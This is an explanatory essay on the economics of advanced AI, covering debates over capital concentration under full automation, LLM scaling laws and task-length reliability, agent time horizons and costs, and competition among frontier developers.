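In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or other shock interrupts the process. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from late 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel say they think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

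One argument against Piketty's history is that labour has been scarce. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Most inventions have also saved labour, which suggests that firms were short of it. On this view, when the rich accumulated capital faster, returns fell and wages rose, which partly reversed the concentration.

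Trammell and Patel expect AI and robots to end this correction. They define *full automation* as a world with abundant capital in which machines can make every good or service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, even for high wages, but production would no longer depend on them. Nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

Capital is already distributed much less equally than income. The essay measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. The richest 1% of households own 54% of American households' shares in listed companies, and the poorest half own 1%. Poorer people keep a larger share of their wealth in their homes, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little value from automation.

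Full automation alone would make incomes very unequal, but inequality would not necessarily keep growing. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an earlier essay on the blog No Set Gauge, in which everybody uses equally good AI investment advisers and earns the same rate of return. Everyone's wealth then grows at the same rate, so the ratio between any two people's fortunes stays the same.

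Trammell and Patel give two reasons to expect the gaps to widen. One is that some people save more than others. Suppose capital earns 20% a year, and one family reinvests 90% of its income while another that starts equally rich reinvests half. After 50 years the first family has about 33 times as much as the second. The return per pound is the same for both, so this divergence doesn't require increasing returns.

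The other reason fortunes concentrate does involve increasing returns, because larger fortunes can earn higher rates of return. If it costs £100,000 a year to find investments that earn one percentage point more, the search pays only for somebody with more than £10 million. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. Ordinary savers also have little access to private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

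Differences in attitudes to risk can also concentrate wealth. Suppose an investor can repeatedly bet on a coin toss that either triples the stake or loses it. Betting everything each time gives the highest average wealth, but leaves a 99.9% chance of ruin within ten tosses. Wealth typically grows fastest if the investor bets a quarter of it each time. This follows the *Kelly rule*, which is to maximise the average logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel conclude that, among people who save equally and have the same opportunities, those who invest in roughly this way will eventually own almost everything.

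### Will capital's share really approach 100%?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70%, but argues that reaching 100% takes much stronger assumptions. Workers would have to have no comparative advantage in anything, or capital would have to accumulate without limit. Capital can accumulate without limit only if its return always exceeds depreciation plus what savers require for waiting, however much capital exists.

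Suppose the elasticity is 2, as in the third row of the table, and capital initially returns 45% a year before depreciation. As capital accumulates, the return falls towards 15% but never below it. If machines lose 5% of their value each year and savers require 3%, the return stays above the 8% needed, so capital grows for ever and its share approaches 100%. But if machines lose 30% a year, as Albrecht thinks plausible for advanced AI hardware, the return has to be at least 33%, so accumulation stops when capital's share is about 45%.

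Albrecht argues that rapid progress makes machines better substitutes for workers but also makes last year's machines obsolete. This is a good reason to doubt that a high elasticity is enough, but it is less convincing as a permanent obstacle. Machines become obsolete that quickly only while new ones keep improving, and those improvements raise the return on new investment.

Another objection concerns demand. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2026 interview with Patel that people may pay extra for a human doctor to deliver a diagnosis, even if machines do the rest of the job. If machine-made goods become ten times as plentiful but their price falls to a twentieth, total spending on them halves. Capital's share could then fall even if everything else were fully automated.

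Imas described an experiment in which people offered more for a unique art print by a person than for one by AI. When there were 500 copies, the value of the human-made print fell sharply, while the value of the AI print did not change. This suggests that buyers value a connection with the artist, but it doesn't show how much of their income they would spend on such things if they were far richer.

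Trammell replied that a Mongolian centuries ago might have expected people to tire of horses, yurts and yogurt and spend their growing wealth on singers. Instead, people found new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. He also argued that anyone who never tires of what machines can provide will save more than others and eventually own most of the wealth, so that person's tastes will determine what the economy makes. Imas offered no forecast and said economists lack the demand data that would settle the matter.

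In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi accepts that inequality follows from the premises of Trammell and Patel's essay but rejects those premises. The essay assumes that people will still own the capital, control the AI systems and have their property rights respected, even when human labour and soldiers no longer matter. If AI systems can own property, Zvi expects them to end up with nearly all of it. Trammell and Patel set aside the possibility of AI systems owning property, but discuss whether ordinary people could keep political power. They suggest that the ability to cause destruction may remain widespread even when the ability to produce is not. Zvi doubts that threats would give people much leverage over a state run by machines.

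### Redistribution

Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. People care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves, so an inheritance tax is less likely to discourage them from saving.

Albrecht replies that a capital tax can hurt workers while they still matter to production. Suppose savers insist on a 5% return after tax, and a government takes half of all capital income. Capital then has to earn 10% before tax. If capital's share of income is a third, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1, and we ignore depreciation, the amount of capital must fall by 65% to raise the return to 10%, and wages fall by 29%. Workers would be worse off even if they received all the revenue, because their wages fall by 19.5% of the original national income and the tax raises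 only 11.8%.

This result depends on savers cutting back until they get their 5%, and on people still having wages to lose. Under full automation, the tax slows growth instead, and most people depend on the government for their income. Albrecht limits his objection to the transition, so he is partly arguing about a different period from Trammell and Patel.

Capital can also leave a country that taxes it. Suppose somebody has equal investments in two countries and puts all new money into the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, they would have twice as much there as in the other country after about a decade, and at a 100% return, after less than a year. If robots can work anywhere, a tax haven would no longer need a large population to have a large economy, and might outgrow the countries trying to pressure it. Trammell and Patel therefore think that the tax would have to be global.

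The economist Tom Holden, whose objection Zvi reports, would tax consumption instead. A constant consumption tax takes the same fraction whether people spend now or later, so it doesn't discourage saving. Trammell and Patel agree, and add that paying the revenue out equally would spread consumption. But they expect ownership of capital to keep concentrating if large investors earn higher returns. Giving everyone shares would spread ownership directly. Imas likes that this would make people less dependent on whoever is in power, but points out that a government might choose the wrong companies.

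Whether a consumption tax is enough depends on why inequality is bad. Zvi would be content if everybody were immensely rich and some people also owned galaxies, and he notes that a very small tax could pay for that. He worries mainly that the owners of great fortunes can turn them into political power. A consumption tax leaves that power largely intact, because the owners can buy influence without living in luxury.

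## From compute to capability

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its *parameters*, numbers that training adjusts to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the number of parameters and the amount of data and compute used in training.

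### What ten times the compute buys

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss fell roughly as C^(−0.05), where C is compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which removes about 11% of it. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left and takes ten times as much additional compute. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that halving the loss at this rate takes about a million times the compute.

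In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a different formula, often called the Chinchilla law after a model they trained:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the *irreducible loss*, which remains however large the model is, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms make up the *reducible loss*.

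*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives 0.35 as a typical value for both exponents. If the developer divides compute well, the reducible loss then falls as C^(−0.175). Ten times the compute cuts this loss by 33%, and halving it takes about 52 times the compute. Much of the difference from Kaplan's figure of a million arises because Kaplan's formula had no floor and so treated the whole loss as reducible.

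In the Chinchilla results, the loss bends away from a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. Ord argues that this makes scaling look even worse, but a constant E would produce the bend even if the reducible loss followed an exact power law. Returns diminish steeply under either formula, and the bend doesn't show that they diminish faster than Kaplan thought.

### Dividing compute between parameters and data

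Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data. One per cent more parameters costs as much compute as one per cent more data. At the best split, both must therefore reduce the loss by the same amount:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

This is the rule of equal marginal returns for a divided budget. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives the solution, in which N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) shows that the same condition determines how much of the reducible loss each term contributes. If the exponents are equal, each term contributes half, and parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

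Suppose a developer starts at the best split, both exponents are 0.35, and compute grows a hundredfold.

| Parameters | Data | Reducible loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times | 55% |
| 20 times | 5 times | 54% |
| 100 times | no change | 40% |

Doubling the model beyond its best size wastes little compute, but putting all the compute into parameters wastes a lot. The half of the reducible loss that depends on data would remain however large the model became.

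Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended training on about 20 tokens per parameter at every scale. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, with about the same training compute.

Later work has made the best split less certain. One of Hoffmann's methods was to train models of several sizes with the same compute, fit a parabola to their losses, and take its lowest point as the best size. The real curve is only approximately a parabola, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* argues that this biases the results.

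The estimated best model size also depends on the choice of formula. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a law that includes the number of training steps and the amount of data the model processes in each step. The best model size this law implies matches that of a direct Chinchilla fit only within a small range of compute, and the paper expresses doubt that the law is a good guide to choosing model size.

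*Skaling* (2026) uses a scaling law in which the effects of parameters and data can interact. On one large set of training runs, this law implies that the best number of tokens per parameter falls with compute C, as C^(−0.11), while the Chinchilla law implies that it rises as C^0.03. If compute grew a thousandfold, the ratio would fall by about half under the first law and rise by 23% under the second. The direction depends on the data and the type of model, so there may be no universal ratio. These revisions change how a developer should divide compute between parameters and data, but returns still diminish.

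### From step accuracy to task length

A lower loss is useful only if it helps the model do something, and many useful tasks take hundreds of steps. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, the steps fail independently, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to calculate the longest task a model completes half the time, which is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps.

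| Accuracy on each step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% removes nine in ten of its mistakes and lets it finish tasks ten times as long, though the improvement looks trivial on a test of single steps. Task length is therefore convex in accuracy. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests with short tasks can make progress appear to slow while the length of task a model can finish is still growing exponentially. For example, task length doubles from 8 steps to 16 and then to 32 as accuracy rises from 91.7% to 95.8% and then to 97.9%.

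Whether task length is also convex in compute depends on how much compute it takes to reduce the error rate. At high accuracy, task length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. If the error rate falls as C^(−g), where C is compute, then task length grows as C^g. This is convex only if g is above 1, meaning that halving the error rate takes less than twice the compute.

If step errors fell only as fast as Kaplan's loss, a model with ten times the compute could complete tasks 12% longer. If they fell as fast as the reducible loss in the Chinchilla example, the tasks could be 50% longer. Nobody has shown that errors on real tasks follow either curve, and they could fall much faster. But the step formula alone doesn't turn diminishing returns to compute into increasing ones.

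### Testing models on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at long tasks even when told exactly what to do. They gave each model a list pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add the word's number to a running total.

The experiments tested two families of models with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model's chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns, whereas a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit of size didn't appear to diminish. Each family had at most four sizes, though, which is too few to establish a reliable scaling law.

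To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on that turn when the record was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors. One mistake therefore makes another more likely, contrary to the assumption that errors are independent.

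Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for correct answers makes a model less likely to continue a pattern of errors. Another possible reason is that the models' earlier reasoning was no longer in the record.

Written reasoning also helped when a model had to add many numbers in a single turn. Even models with hundreds of billions of parameters couldn't reliably add more than six without it. When it reasoned in writing, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers correctly at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the independent-steps formula, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 2,000, so both would score above 99.9% on a test of single steps.

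Real tasks differ from this one in ways that can make success more or less likely. An agent may have to choose among many possible actions, which creates more ways to fail. But it may also notice its mistakes, and if it repairs nine out of ten before they do any harm, it can complete tasks ten times as long.

### Do failures on real tasks follow the same pattern?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has studied more realistic tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's *50% time horizon* as the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, usually several times longer than the agent takes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the current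 set of 228 tasks. METR typically has about four people attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. This is the independent-steps model with minutes in place of steps. It implies that an agent's 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon.

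Later analyses fitted a curve that allows the risk of failure to change during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that the curve's shape parameter was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. A value of 1 would mean that the risk is constant, and a lower value that it falls. With parameters in the reported range, the 80% horizon would be between 15% and 28% of the 50% horizon. In 2026 Ord withdrew his hypothesis and concluded that the risk probably falls as a task proceeds.

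But the risk of failure can also appear to fall when it is constant within every task. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 1,000 minutes. The average success rate drops to 75% for 10-minute tasks and 47% for 100-minute tasks, then barely changes between 100 and 110 minutes because the agent has already failed nearly all the difficult tasks.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that success rates for tasks of different lengths can't distinguish between these explanations. METR's repeated runs suggest that differences between tasks matter a great deal. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

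### Ord's case that scaling is inefficient

*The Scaling Paradox* argues that people mistake predictable progress for efficient progress. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much training compute as the model before. In most other activities, a noticeable improvement would be a disappointing return on 70 times the resources. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, by a factor of about three a year on the estimates Ord cites. But he argues that they shift the whole curve without changing its exponent, so each further gain still needs a large multiple of the compute.

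Part of this depends on Ord's scale, which defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss from 6 to 3 doubles accuracy. Another common measure, *perplexity*, is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The same improvement cuts perplexity from about 403 to 20. That sounds far more impressive than halving the loss, although a million times the compute is still a lot to use for it.

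Ord doesn't conclude that developers were foolish to scale. They had room to spend thousands of times more than anyone had before, and the possible benefits were enormous. He also accepts that income could grow faster than spending even if technical measures improve slowly.

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* argues that *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, needs much more compute to achieve the same gain than the model needs when answering questions. In 2024, OpenAI published two charts of its o1 model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for secondary school students. A hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%. A hundred times as much compute when answering the questions raised it from about 20% to 80%. At these rates, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times the compute to raise the score from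 20% to 80%.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile at first because developers used so little of it. If it takes 1% as much compute as the earlier stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought in October 2025 that the leading developers were approaching this point.

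*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, replies that the estimate of 10,000 rests on a few points from charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes. It adds that better training methods can change the slope, and cites a smaller experiment in which one method's slope was more than twice another's. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the total. These are good reasons to distrust the exact ratio, but they don't suggest that returns to reinforcement learning increase.

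### Compute at run time

A developer that spends more on training pays the extra cost once, however many people use the model. *Run-time compute*, also called inference compute, costs money each time somebody uses the model. More of it lets a model write a longer chain of reasoning, or an agent make more attempts and checks. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that developers can also use run-time compute during training, for example to generate material from which a later model learns. That cost doesn't recur with every user.

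More run-time compute often produces steady gains at first. Ord finds that 100 times as much compute commonly raises a model's score on a reasoning test from about 20% to 80%, after which there is little room to improve.

Ord examines longer tasks in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a METR chart that compares time horizons with spending per task. The curves are S-shaped and end in a plateau. He divides the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it, and calls the point with the lowest hourly cost the *sweet spot*. He writes that diminishing marginal returns begin there, but they begin earlier, as in the example of the 20-unit projects.

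At their sweet spots, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Longer tasks were far more expensive. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. Ord warns that some of the OpenAI prices were estimates and may be several times too high. An agent at its 50% time horizon also fails half the time, so the cost per completed task is higher than these figures.

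Epoch AI accepts that run-time costs can be large for a new capability but doubts that they stay large. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell by about two-thirds in eight months. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI cautions that costs may fall more slowly outside such tests, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do unusually well on the tests.

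The disagreement is partly about which quantity to measure. METR (2026) distinguishes a model's score at a high level of spending from the spending it needs to reach a fixed score. Ord's evidence concerns the cost of the best performance available at one time, while Epoch AI's concerns how quickly an existing level of performance becomes cheaper. The best available performance can become more expensive even as the cost of reaching an existing level falls.

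METR has also compared agents with people at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task with no natural end. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that people needed 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1% improvement. That estimate is very uncertain because much of the work went into ideas that failed. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on a version that people had already improved many times, and the models made only small contributions.

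### Three measures of the same progress

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index and has estimated that the best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. The rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 167 in September 2026 was slightly faster. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year over a longer period. If compute alone were responsible for the recent rise in the index, each tenfold increase in compute would add about 20 points. Capability would then grow with the logarithm of compute, with strongly diminishing returns.

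By contrast, METR estimated in March 2025 that time horizons were doubling every seven months. In January 2026, it released new estimates based on more tasks, which put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days (METR 2026). That March, it corrected an error that had inflated some recent values. Later that spring, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated that time horizons were doubling about every four months.

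The table shows the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to compute under two assumptions. In the third column, a fivefold annual increase in training compute accounts for all the growth in the time horizon. In the last column, better algorithms also make each unit of compute three times as effective every year, so effective compute grows fifteenfold a year.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Elasticity if only compute matters | Elasticity if algorithms also improve |
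|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 4 months | 8 times | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| 89 days | 17 times | 1.77 | 1.05 |

An elasticity above 1 means the time horizon is convex in compute. At a doubling time of four months, the assumption about algorithms determines whether returns appear to increase or diminish. Neither column properly estimates the return to compute, because data and spending on run-time compute were growing too. Ord notes that agents now generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task as they did seven years ago. Some of the growth in time horizons may therefore come from using more compute per attempt.

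The same problem arises when METR (2026) examines how much AI has accelerated AI research. A faster rise in time horizons or in Epoch AI's index doesn't show what caused it. To isolate the return to compute, researchers would need models that differ in training compute but have the same algorithms, data and run-time budget. Leading developers seldom release such a set of models.

The newest time horizons are the least reliable. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model can do nearly all the available tasks, a 20-hour horizon is hard to distinguish from a much longer one. Even an accurate figure wouldn't apply to all work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it expects time horizons on economically valuable tasks to vary by several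 orders of magnitude.

### Does more training compute make workers more productive?

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, studied how the compute behind a model affects the people who use it. Merali randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 AI models or to no AI. They completed 1,800 tasks of about ten minutes each, and other translators graded the results. Merali (2025), also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, used a similar design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers.

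| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time per task with 10 times the training compute | −12.3% | about −6% |
| Implied elasticity of working speed | 0.057 | 0.026 |
| Change in quality of work with 10 times the training compute | +0.18 standard deviations | no clear change |

The translators' earnings per minute, which reflected both speed and quality, rose by 16.1% for each tenfold increase in compute. Time per task fell by 21.1% for slower translators, compared with 4.9% for faster ones.

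The result for consultants, analysts and managers is much less certain. If compute had no effect, random variation would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the table about 31% of the time. The evidence for general progress was stronger. Time per task fell by about 8% with each year of newer models. Merali attributes 56% of that gain to compute and the rest to better algorithms, but this split depends on the uncertain estimate for compute. Models with more compute also tended to be newer, so some of the apparent return to compute may come from better algorithms.

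As compute increased, the models' own answers improved much more than those of the people using them. On tasks that required analysis or writing but no outside tools, the grade for a model's unaided answer rose by about half a point out of seven for each tenfold increase in compute. The best models scored above 6. People without AI averaged 3.5, and people with AI averaged about 4.3 regardless of which model they used. Users improved the weaker models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse.

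Both experiments imply steeply diminishing returns, since an elasticity of 0.057 means that doubling the compute makes a translator only 4% faster. But they measured help with short tasks, and the later participants used a simple chat window with few tools. Neither covers cases where an agent completes a long task it previously couldn't do at all.

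## Competition among developers of frontier AI

By most measures, compute has steeply diminishing returns in capability. A *frontier developer*, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available, may still gain a great deal by outspending its rivals. Whether it does depends on how its revenue changes with capability and how soon rivals can offer something similar.

### What a better model earns

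*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses a simple formula for the price at which a developer can sell tokens:

p = ωf(q) − δt.

Here q is the model's quality, t is the number of tokens sold, and ω and δ are positive constants. The function f converts quality into willingness to pay, and it can have diminishing returns. If running the model costs nothing and there is no rival, the developer can earn at most (ωf(q))²/4δ.

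Suppose a developer that sells t units can charge 10 − t for each. It earns the most by selling 5 units at a price of 5, for revenue of 25. If a better model raises the price to 20 − t, the developer sells 10 units at 10 and earns 100. Doubling the maximum willingness to pay quadruples revenue, because the developer sells more units and charges more for each. If this maximum grows only with the square root of quality, revenue is still proportional to quality. Revenue can still have diminishing returns to compute. If doubling the maximum requires ten times as much compute, the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute is only about 0.6.

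A rival limits how much a developer can charge. Suppose every customer values a job at $100 if model A does it and $90 if model B does it, and either model costs $10 to run. Without competition, A's developer could charge just under $100. If B's developer cuts its price to $10, A's developer can charge only about $20, for a profit of about $10 per job. If both models then become worth $50 more to customers, A's developer still earns about $10 per job. The value of AI to customers can therefore rise steeply while developers' profits stay the same.

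The first $10 of improvement only brings B level with A, so B's developer earns nothing from it. Each further dollar of improvement earns the developer a dollar per job. The payoff is convex around the point where B takes the lead, which gives a developer that is behind a reason either to invest heavily or to stop trying.

### Competition and the incentive to reach the frontier

*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) includes competition in a model of AI's demand for energy. Capability x runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most that current methods can achieve. Customers will pay θx^λ, and reaching x takes x^(1+α) units of compute. The elasticity of value with respect to compute is therefore λ/(1+α), which plays the same role as ab in the earlier combination of a logarithm and an exponential. If this elasticity exceeds 1 and the price of energy is constant, a single developer should either reach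 the frontier or build nothing.

Gui and Dai estimate these exponents from data for 2023 to 2025.

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 3.46 | 3.19 | 1.98 |
| Compute needed to double capability | 5.5 times | 5.5 times | 5.5 times |
| Value when capability doubles | 11.0 times | 9.1 times | 3.9 times |
| Elasticity of value with respect to compute | 1.40 | 1.29 | 0.80 |

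The paper then considers two developers that first choose their capability and then their prices. Sharing the market lowers θ for each developer, and competition can also make revenue less responsive to capability, which has the same effect as a lower λ. Both changes make the last steps towards the frontier less profitable. In the paper's numerical experiments, only one developer survives in a small market. Competition keeps at least one developer short of the frontier in a medium-sized market, but both reach it in a large one. Competition therefore reduces the incentive to scale, but may not reduce it enough to change what developers do.

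The estimates in the table are weak evidence that value is convex in compute. Each λ rests on three annual observations, and Gui and Dai warn that the margins of error are too wide to classify any region firmly, although the American result held up under several methods. They estimate willingness to pay from investment in AI, and compute from the electricity that data centres use. Because they compare both with the same measure of capability, the elasticity mainly reflects how much faster investment grew than electricity use. Optimistic investors can increase investment long before customers pay more for better models.

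### High fixed costs and cheap copies

Frontier AI development meets the conditions for a natural monopoly. Training a model is a fixed cost, and serving one more customer is comparatively cheap. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. The developer can spread that cost over many industries because the same model can write code, plan holidays and edit documents.

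Korinek and Vipra also report that spending on compute for frontier models had grown about threefold a year. The number of developers that can survive depends on whether sales keep up. In the simple version of Sutton's model, each of n equal firms earns S/n² before fixed costs, where S is total sales. Suppose sales now support nine developers and training costs triple every year. If sales also triple every year, all nine can survive, but if sales only double, only four can survive after four years.

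Recent sales have grown faster than that. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, collects the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic announced when they raised money. These figures are unaudited *run rates*, which extrapolate recent sales to a full year.

| Announcement | Annual run rate | Company valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | over $5 billion | $183 billion |
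| Anthropic, February 2026 | $14 billion | $380 billion |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | about $24 billion | $852 billion |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | over $47 billion | $965 billion |

The two companies' figures may not be comparable, because developers differ in whether they count all the money customers pay through cloud companies or only their own share. The growth also doesn't show how revenue responds to capability, because while models were improving, customers were also learning to use them and developers were adding computing capacity to serve more people.

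High revenue doesn't guarantee a profit either. Peterson cites a report that Anthropic's operating losses exceeded $8 billion in 2025, on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Later reports describe better earnings.

### Frequent changes of leader

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technological lead. OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, together had 69% of the market for generative AI at the end of 2023. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons by users, the top model would beat the fourth-ranked developer's best model only 58% of the time. One of the top three developers, xAI, was 17 months old when it released its model.

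Prices fell too. OpenAI cut its price for generating text by 92% in less than 20 months. Many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. This is close to what economists call *Bertrand competition*, where firms with near-identical products undercut one another until price equals marginal cost.

The lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Some of these changes reflect the timing of releases, because two equally strong developers that release models in alternate months will keep overtaking each other. Epoch AI also finds that the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, lag the frontier by about four months.

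Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that concentration in the market for running models has fallen by more than half in three years, from 4,558 to 2,086. The measure adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The drop is equivalent to going from about two equal companies to about five.

Such fierce competition may not last, because prices that only cover running costs leave nothing to pay for training. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms also went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Developers may be accepting losses now because each hopes to be one of the survivors.

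Peterson calculates what revenue would justify the valuations in the table. If investors require a 15% annual return and a quarter of revenue eventually becomes free cash, OpenAI needs annual revenue of $1.32 trillion in ten years, and Anthropic needs $1.47 trillion. If investors accept 10% and 40% of revenue becomes free cash, OpenAI needs $347 billion and Anthropic $386 billion. In the first case, about three-quarters of each company's value comes from cash earned after the tenth year, so a brief period of high profits wouldn't justify the valuations.

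These valuations don't require one company to dominate. Peterson compares the totals with a hypothetical market of $5 trillion a year. The two companies together would need 56% or 15% of that market, depending on the total. They could also earn money in other ways, such as royalties on drugs that their models help to discover. But a company that controls laboratories, factories or distribution might keep most of that profit, even if it depends on someone else's model.

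### What buyers pay for

Many customers stay with a model after a cheap equivalent appears. If they always switched to the best model, or to the cheapest of several equal ones, a four-month lead would be worth little. A model that cost $2 billion to train and earned $200 million a month above its running costs would bring in only $800 million before it lost all its customers.

The best evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers can buy access to hundreds of models through one connection. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied daily usage there between January and April 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens and scored 60% on a coding test, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73%. Software developers still used Claude more. The comparison is imperfect because Google at first limited how much customers could use Gemini.

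When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of the previous Sonnet model fell, but usage of rival models didn't visibly change. Usage of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model, grew quickly without an obvious drop in usage of any competitor. Fradkin concludes that customers have different preferences as well as different budgets. A developer can therefore keep customers without having the most capable model.

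*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis with a full year of OpenRouter data and records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, but consistently had less than 30% of usage. Customers evidently value something the tests don't measure, perhaps reliability or how well a model works with their software.

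The value of extra capability also depends on the task. Programmers mostly use models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play use much less capable ones. When usage is ranked by model capability, even the 90th percentile is well below the best model available. Willingness to pay levels off at different points for different tasks. Once a model translates well enough, for example, a better one adds little. A new frontier model may therefore earn a lot from programmers and almost nothing from translators, so developers further behind can still find customers.

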